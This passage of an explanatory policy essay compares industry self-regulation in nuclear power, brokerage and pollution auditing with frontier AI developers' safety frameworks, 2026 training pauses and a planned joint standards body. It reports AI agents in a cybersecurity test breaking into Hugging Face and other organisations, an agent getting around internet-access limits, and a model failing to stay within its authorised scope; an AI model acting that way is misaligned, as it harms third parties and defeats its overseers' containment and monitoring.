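The strongest case for self-regulation of a catastrophic risk is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded INPO later that year, and all of them joined. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every reactor in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*. Operators also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because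 federal law makes all of them contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

The chemical companies also had a shared reputation, but INPO did not let its members grade themselves. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, looks for weaknesses and grades the plant. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so a poor grade is embarrassing in front of the people whose opinion they value most. It can also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

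INPO is backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. INPO normally keeps its inspection reports confidential so that staff will talk openly about mistakes, but King and Lenox report that it had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees described the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". INPO could therefore be friendly most of the time and still threaten to involve the NRC if a company ignored it.

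According to King and Lenox, Rees considers INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The record since 1979 fits that view, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. But every operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in their earlier draft, describe this as a general difficulty with programmes in concentrated industries, which nearly all companies adopt at once. The NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience could also explain some of the improvement. The case for INPO is therefore stronger on its design than on measured results. INPO shows that competitors can inspect each other seriously for decades, but it is unclear how much of the improvement would have happened under the regulator alone.

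Weak competition among the operators also helped. There were few of them, and government regulation limited how much they competed. A company did not expect to lose customers by teaching another how to prevent a pump from failing.

### FINRA, a private body with legal powers

Brokers do compete for customers, and the United States regulates them through an industry body with much stronger powers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that took its present form in 2007. More than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees. It writes rules for how firms treat customers, tests and registers the people who sell investments, and inspects firms' records. It can fine, suspend or expel firms and brokers.

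Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could go on making chemicals.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA in turn. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, and most need the agency's approval. The SEC can also change the rules, inspect FINRA, and hear appeals from firms and brokers whom FINRA has punished. This arrangement lets the industry supply money and expertise while a public agency keeps final authority. Rival AI companies are now planning a standards body modeled on it.

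As with INPO, almost every firm in the industry belongs to FINRA, so there is no good comparison group for measuring how much harm it prevents. FINRA can also miss problems despite its powers. Both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm before its collapse in 2008, and neither uncovered his fraud, which was one of the largest in history. FINRA also deals mainly with harm to customers, who can complain and bring claims. People outside the transaction would have to rely more on the examiners.

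### Who pays the auditor

The reliability of an outside inspection depends on the inspector's reasons for telling the truth. The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who sent the results to the state's environmental regulator. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

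Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in 2013. They divided 473 factories into two groups at random, which removes the selection problem because no factory chose its own group. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting factories choose them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

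Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference was mainly due to incentives and not to a few dishonest firms. The factories, especially those that had polluted the most, responded by reducing their emissions.

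The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. A regulator could also punish factories that broke legal limits. Honest reports might have achieved much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

### How far AI developers meet the conditions

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King later described three features that the more effective programmes share. Someone outside the industry, such as a government or campaigning organisation, can discipline members. Evaluation is clear and impartial, often because third parties do it. The programmes also have a forum for revising the rules. The studies also suggest that self-regulation works best when members gain directly from the improvement, as employers do from fewer injuries.

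AI developers meet some of these conditions. Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes agreement and peer pressure easier, and an accident at one could damage them all. They can also easily create a forum, as the foundation that looks after MCP shows. But a shared reputation gave chemical companies a reason to start Responsible Care but not enough reason to reduce pollution. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect an industry's reputation by changing what people believe about it instead of dealing with the problem. AI developers would be more tempted to do this, because outsiders can see even less of their work than they could of chemical emissions, which companies had to report.

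Peer inspection would also be harder than in the nuclear industry. AI labs sell to the same customers, and an engineer from a rival lab who spent two weeks watching a training run might learn methods worth a great deal of money. Independent auditors could avoid this problem, but a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Accreditation provides some check on the auditors. AI companies could go further without waiting for a law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

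It is less clear what the auditors would measure. In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the readings. Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk from AI in this way, so auditors would mostly have to check companies' precautions. These checks are still useful, and INPO's inspectors also spend much of their time on how people work. But without a good measure of danger, it is harder to tell whether the precautions are sufficient or whether a programme is working.

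AI developers are probably furthest from meeting the condition of outside discipline. No US agency licenses AI training as the NRC licenses reactors, and no law requires developers to join an industry body before training a model. If a voluntary association expelled a lab for ignoring its safety rules, the lab might lose some customers and some of its reputation, but it could continue training the same model.

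## Have AI companies adopted rules on catastrophic risk without being made to?

Frontier developers began publishing rules on catastrophic risk in 2023, before any law required them to. The rules directly address the risks of developing AI, which the early IEEE and ISO standards hardly did. Publishing such rules is easier for a company than following them when they interfere with a valuable model.

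### From a test to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy specifying the safeguards it must have in place before going further with a model that has certain dangerous capabilities.

One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI rates a model "High" in this category if it gives people with only a basic technical background enough help to create a known threat. The model must also help them meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would.

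OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. The tests cover five stages of creating a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can add slower tests, such as questioning by experts or laboratory studies. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the results.

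If the group concludes that the model is High, OpenAI identifies the ways someone could use it to cause severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each, it chooses safeguards and a way to measure whether they work. For example, the model might refuse dangerous requests while automated monitors look for users who get around the refusals. OpenAI also needs to secure the model against theft. The group recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

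For a High model, the safeguards against misuse only have to be ready before release. The next level, "Critical", includes models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. These models need safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified them. This is close to the kind of rule that Cihon thought unlikely to appear by itself, since it restricts research that no customer sees and could be very expensive to follow. But OpenAI sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results itself, and outsiders take part when OpenAI invites them.

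### Did one company's policy push others to match it?

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy covered "containment risks", which come from merely possessing a powerful model. For instance, someone might steal the model, or it might escape while the company was using it internally.

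OpenAI published the first version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

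Anthropic (2026) had hoped for this kind of spread, which it calls a "race to the top". Once one company has a safety policy, staff, customers and officials can ask its rivals why they have none. The first policy also makes the next one easier to write. Anthropic hoped such policies would eventually become voluntary industry standards or influence legislation.

There is good evidence that AI companies have copied each other's safety rules. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for deciding which risks to track. Anthropic says that some companies have introduced filters similar to its own for bioweapon requests. Anthropic is judging its own influence, but OpenAI's footnotes and the order of events support its claim.

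It is less clear that the market drove the spread. Anthropic based its policy on a proposal from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the non-profit research group now called METR, and on policy ideas then emerging from governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies. Seven leading companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and governments organised the Seoul summit. Officials did not force anyone to sign, but they asked in public, and the companies knew that the same officials could propose laws. In Cihon's terms, this was probably a mild form of outside intervention.

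Publishing a policy is also much easier than following it. Every member of the chemical industry's trade association adopted its Responsible Care codes, but the codes did not speed up members' progress on pollution. Publication is also now only partly voluntary, because California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring some developers to have frameworks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for those laws. That part of the race to the top went roughly as Anthropic had hoped.

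### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It added in a footnote that even if other companies' models already pose the same danger, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

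The rewrite, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations, because it sees a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

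An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead:** it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Competitors are careful:** there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
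| **A competitor has a better safeguard:** Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has promised to delay when it has enough of a lead to do so or when its competitors are also being careful. It makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. The two-lab dilemma is hard because both conditions may fail. The second promise also requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single secretive one is enough to keep it from applying.

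Conditional promises can be useful, because an offer to match careful competitors could encourage them to be careful. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and others signed in Seoul not to build a model with intolerable risks, which had no exception for competition. Companies could avoid directly contradicting that promise only because they could each set their own thresholds for intolerable risk.

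The change had other causes besides competition. Anthropic says its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Some safeguards may also be more than any company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strongest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

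Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It says it rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also added regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic is taking, but they have a weaker promise to hold it to. In April 2026, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

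In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in a short public summary of its framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened, judges that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

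The reasoning works fairly well for some kinds of misuse. If a competitor releases a model without protections that is as useful to a terrorist as OpenAI's, the terrorist can use the competitor's model, so OpenAI's filters prevent little harm and mostly inconvenience legitimate users. It fails for a model that escapes during training, because a second lab with weak containment adds a second chance of an accident, however careless the first lab was.

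If OpenAI applied its own conditions strictly, it would therefore not relax containment just because a competitor had. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and the last one is weak on its own. On a ten-point scale of protection, it would let a lab at 9 drop to 3 if its competitor was at 2. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the whole framework "isn't much of a commitment".

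### What outside checks found

The White House commitments give the best measure of whether companies do what they promise, because sixteen companies had signed the same ones by 2024. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published scores for how well each company's disclosures showed it had met the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half.

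Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A company could have excellent security without disclosing it, so the scores do not prove that the weights were easy to steal. But competitors and customers could not verify undisclosed security. This is roughly what Cihon would predict for a practice so far removed from what customers inspect.

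The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asks outside experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep highly advanced AI under control. These grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement and the institute's choice of criteria. They measure how adequate the companies' precautions look rather than whether the companies kept their promises.

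Neither exercise measures how much the precautions reduce risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on that question.

In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the policy's first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform its best. Leaving these out can make the model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

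Few companies volunteer this much about their own failures. Still, the company that broke the rules also decided how serious the lapses were and then relaxed one of the rules. Similarly, in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. That may be true, but Anthropic did not need any outsider to agree before it made the change.

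### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were taking part in a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

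OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, or roughly $1 on monitoring for every $5 spent on computing for its models.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set out the safeguards it would require and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

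The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at this point until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August. The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI kept some work on Astra on hold during August. However, OpenAI already had a Critical model it wanted to release when it decided what requirements such a model would have to meet.

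Later in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements were slowing releases, and that it was holding models back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

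Anthropic announced a further delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company wanted to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions), and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

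The delay is also fairly small compared with how fast Anthropic is moving. METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the company would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year at the new speed as in a full year at the old one.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the safety work is finished. Anthropic also kept releasing products that were ready for sale. But in October it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the article accepts that something was postponed. It also reports that Anthropic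 had earlier held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

### Why did the companies hold back?

These decisions are evidence against a very pessimistic version of Cihon's claim, that companies never make a major sacrifice for safety unless forced. As far as the public knows, no regulator ordered any of the pauses. But the pauses don't all have the same explanation, and ordinary commercial motives could easily explain some of them.

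Customers had an interest in how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, because a business that lets an agent use its email and files needs the agent to stay within the permission it has given. By shelving the model, OpenAI protected third parties, but it also avoided selling a product with a serious defect. Customers' interests are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's November delay, because customers could not see the training run and would not have known whether it was early or late.

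Reputation and legal exposure probably mattered after the break-ins, because the victims were identifiable companies that could complain in public and perhaps sue. Most development risks give much less warning. The break-ins therefore show how companies react to a public failure, but they are weak evidence of what companies would do after a near miss that only their own staff knew about.

It is harder to tell whether investors reward caution. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that some critics saw the chief executives' calls for a slowdown as an attempt to please investors before their companies sold shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the training delay, and rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence either way, because investors could have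 read about the delay in October, and a major index provider was adding Anthropic's shares to its indexes on the same day, which forced some funds to buy them.

Staff have put pressure on AI companies, though it is unclear how much this achieved. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were stifling safety work. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, worried about letting the leading labs police themselves and called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law". Such employees can embarrass a company and make it harder to recruit, but their complaints suggest they could not always get what they wanted from inside.

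Fear of regulation also had mixed effects. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, and members of Congress were asking for stricter rules. But the White House was moving away from regulation, and had just praised the industry's "self-policing" at the signing of a voluntary accord. Anthropic still announced another delay two months later, which one might not have expected if the threat of new federal law had been the companies' main motive.

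Real concern about the risk is the simplest explanation for that delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he was working on the risks of AI as early as 2016, long before he had a company to promote. Concern and self-interest usually favor the same action in these cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The two would conflict if a company had to give up a large lead because of a danger that no outsider could see. The Mythos delay may be the closest example, but the evidence that Anthropic lost much of its lead comes from Amodei.

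Both companies now want rules that would also bind their competitors. Amodei's essay calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for the government to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. OpenAI wants developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before they build a more powerful one. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for such standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for no longer promising to pause alone.

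## Why are rival AI companies now planning a joint standards body?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has published technical reports on testing models for dangerous capabilities, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about security flaws and threats. But the Forum only advises its members. It does not inspect them, and it has no public procedure for punishing a member that ignores its advice. Three of its founders are now planning a standards body that could require more of them.

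### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, published a proposal for an AI standards body on 14 July 2026. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted an American body that would examine the most capable models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation that the SEC supervises. AI companies would provide most of the body's funding, because it would need to hire leading researchers and buy enough computing power for large tests.

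According to the extracts in The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, the body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not it was open source. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release. Testers would then check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved. The body would update its tests every quarter at first and eventually write some private ones, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

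Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The standard would then be enforced in Cihon's sense, and every large AI company would fear the penalty of being unable to release a model there.

However, a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a month of testing at the end would not reduce the risk during that time. For that period, Hassabis mostly encouraged labs to keep strong internal security, vet their staff and pay for safety research, though he also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

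### How a public body became a private one

The US government was already involved by then. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements that let it test models before their public release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, and Amodei called for a federal agency to regulate AI. *AI*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, adds that company leaders asked for more oversight only after the government and Anthropic had a dispute and two of Anthropic's models were blocked.

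Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began discussing a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates these talks to before 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

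Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a public-private regulator, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Both accounts depend on The Information's unnamed sources, so what the White House told the companies is less certain than the public events around it.

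### What the Standards Authority would do

The working group's provisional name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In 李's account it has four intended tasks.

The first is to support third-party testing before a model's release. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but several members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. Nobody had settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

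The second task is to write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment at one lab and staff stop it before it does any damage. The lab has little reason to tell its competitors, even though they may be about to run a test with the same flaw. A reporting rule would have to specify which near misses count, how soon the lab must report them and who may read the report. Altman has said the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents. Reporting is probably the most useful of the four tasks for reducing development risk, because it could cover unreleased models.

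The third reason is to make earlier promises concrete. For example, under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, from July 2023, companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. A company can claim to have kept that promise with almost any security system. A concrete version would specify which kinds of attackers the system must keep out, from ordinary criminals to foreign intelligence services, and how often an outsider must try to break in. It would also show which companies had promised more than they were doing, so the members have reasons to argue about how strict it should be.

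Finally, the Authority would decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. This would address part of the problem the Gujarat experiment exposed, because an incompetent auditor could not get approval and one that approved dangerous work might lose it. But if each lab could choose and pay its own auditor from the approved list, auditors would still have a reason to please their clients.

None of these tasks includes coordinating a slowdown, which was the part of Hassabis's proposal that dealt most directly with a race.

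The reports differ on how far the companies have got in choosing leaders. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, to be chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. 李 mentions both as candidates but says the group had not formally contacted everyone on its list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, whose ideas helped shape Anthropic's first safety policy.

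In early December 2026 the Standards Authority still appeared, from public information, to be only a plan. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but no company announcement or original reporting seems to support this. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on 4 December that the largest developers were still calling for more oversight. That day King Charles III presented a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, and executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August, backed them and said he would spend more time on policy.

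### The White House Accord and its deadlines

A second agreement has moved faster. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The Accord created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It contains four commitments, and on 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates for them. The table takes the commitments' wording from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* and their dates from a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

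| Commitment | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and stop them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
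| **External auditor** | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to hold a first review by 31 January 2027 |

The first commitment covers training as well as products, so the Accord addresses the risks of developing AI in a way few earlier agreements did. Public deadlines also make it easier to notice a company that does nothing.

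The auditor has to judge only whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, not whether they are strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. The certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards to audit. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing. Two companies could therefore meet every deadline with quite different precautions.

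The Standards Authority could fill these gaps if its members allow it. The signatories of the Accord have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They will soon need auditors whom outsiders trust, so a body that qualifies auditors would be useful to them. But no public document connects the two plans, and half of the Accord's signatories are not in the working group.

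### Is this the market at work?

The companies have commercial reasons to want common standards. A company that stops to fix a safety problem loses less if its rivals have to meet the same requirement, and OpenAI gave this reason after its September pause. The Accord also mentions building trust with customers. But these reasons existed in 2024 and 2025, when the same companies were content with the Frontier Model Forum, so they can't explain on their own why the companies wanted a stronger body in 2026.

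The agent incidents probably explain why the plan became urgent in September, when company leaders had to answer questions about them in public, but they cannot explain where the plan came from. Hassabis published his proposal two days before Hugging Face disclosed that anyone had broken into its systems, and Amodei had asked for a federal agency a month before that.

Pressure from employees also grew mainly after the idea was public. Several researchers left leading labs in September with warnings about the technology. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity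 for months before the attack on Hugging Face. Such warnings may matter more once an accident makes them believable to outsiders.

Fear of new federal law looks like a weak explanation for what happened in September. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. State law was a more realistic threat. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), points to an Illinois law that requires safety audits and a Californian process for validating AI auditors. It adds that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that shares many of the Accord's principles. A company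 that expects several states to write different audit rules has a good reason to help write one national standard first.

The White House's reported request is the most direct cause of the plan in its present form. If the report is right, three companies asked for a public regulator and officials told them to agree among themselves first. This doesn't fit the usual account, in which an industry regulates itself to keep the government away. The companies may have expected a friendly regulator, or known they could safely ask for one because this administration would refuse. But Huang and Zuckerberg seem to have taken the proposal seriously enough to oppose it in public.

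The plan is poor evidence that markets alone produce safety standards, because governments had started testing models, had written orders and had apparently asked for the agreement. It is better evidence for what Cihon called a concerted effort by the AI community. His pessimism about what standards would cover was not justified in every case, since the three largest American developers are willing to discuss standards for catastrophic risk. Whether they would follow those standards at a high cost will remain unknown until the Authority exists and finds fault with one of them.

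Another explanation is more cynical. 李 cites someone involved with the Frontier Model Forum who doubts that another organisation will solve the problem, since companies and politicians sometimes create one mainly to respond to public worry. The Forum's history gives this view some support. Its founders announced it in the same month they made their first promises to the White House, and three years later they are discussing how to make such promises concrete.

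### Is it a cartel?

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit supply, raise prices or keep others out. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

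Gomez has good reasons to worry. A large lab can pay for a month of testing much more easily than a small one. The members would also decide which models count as frontier models, and they could set the threshold so that a promising competitor crosses it just as that company begins to take their customers. They would also decide who may work as an auditor.

Hassabis's version contains two safeguards against this. It exempts models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* says the exemption avoids the charge that established companies are using regulation to hold back smaller ones. But the exemption answers that charge only for startups that never intend to build a frontier model. The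 Standards Authority has not announced its membership rules, so it is unclear whether either safeguard has survived.

Cohere's later conduct suggests it objects to the authors more than to the idea. In November it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing. It is not clear how anyone will enforce this declaration either.

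### What antitrust law allows

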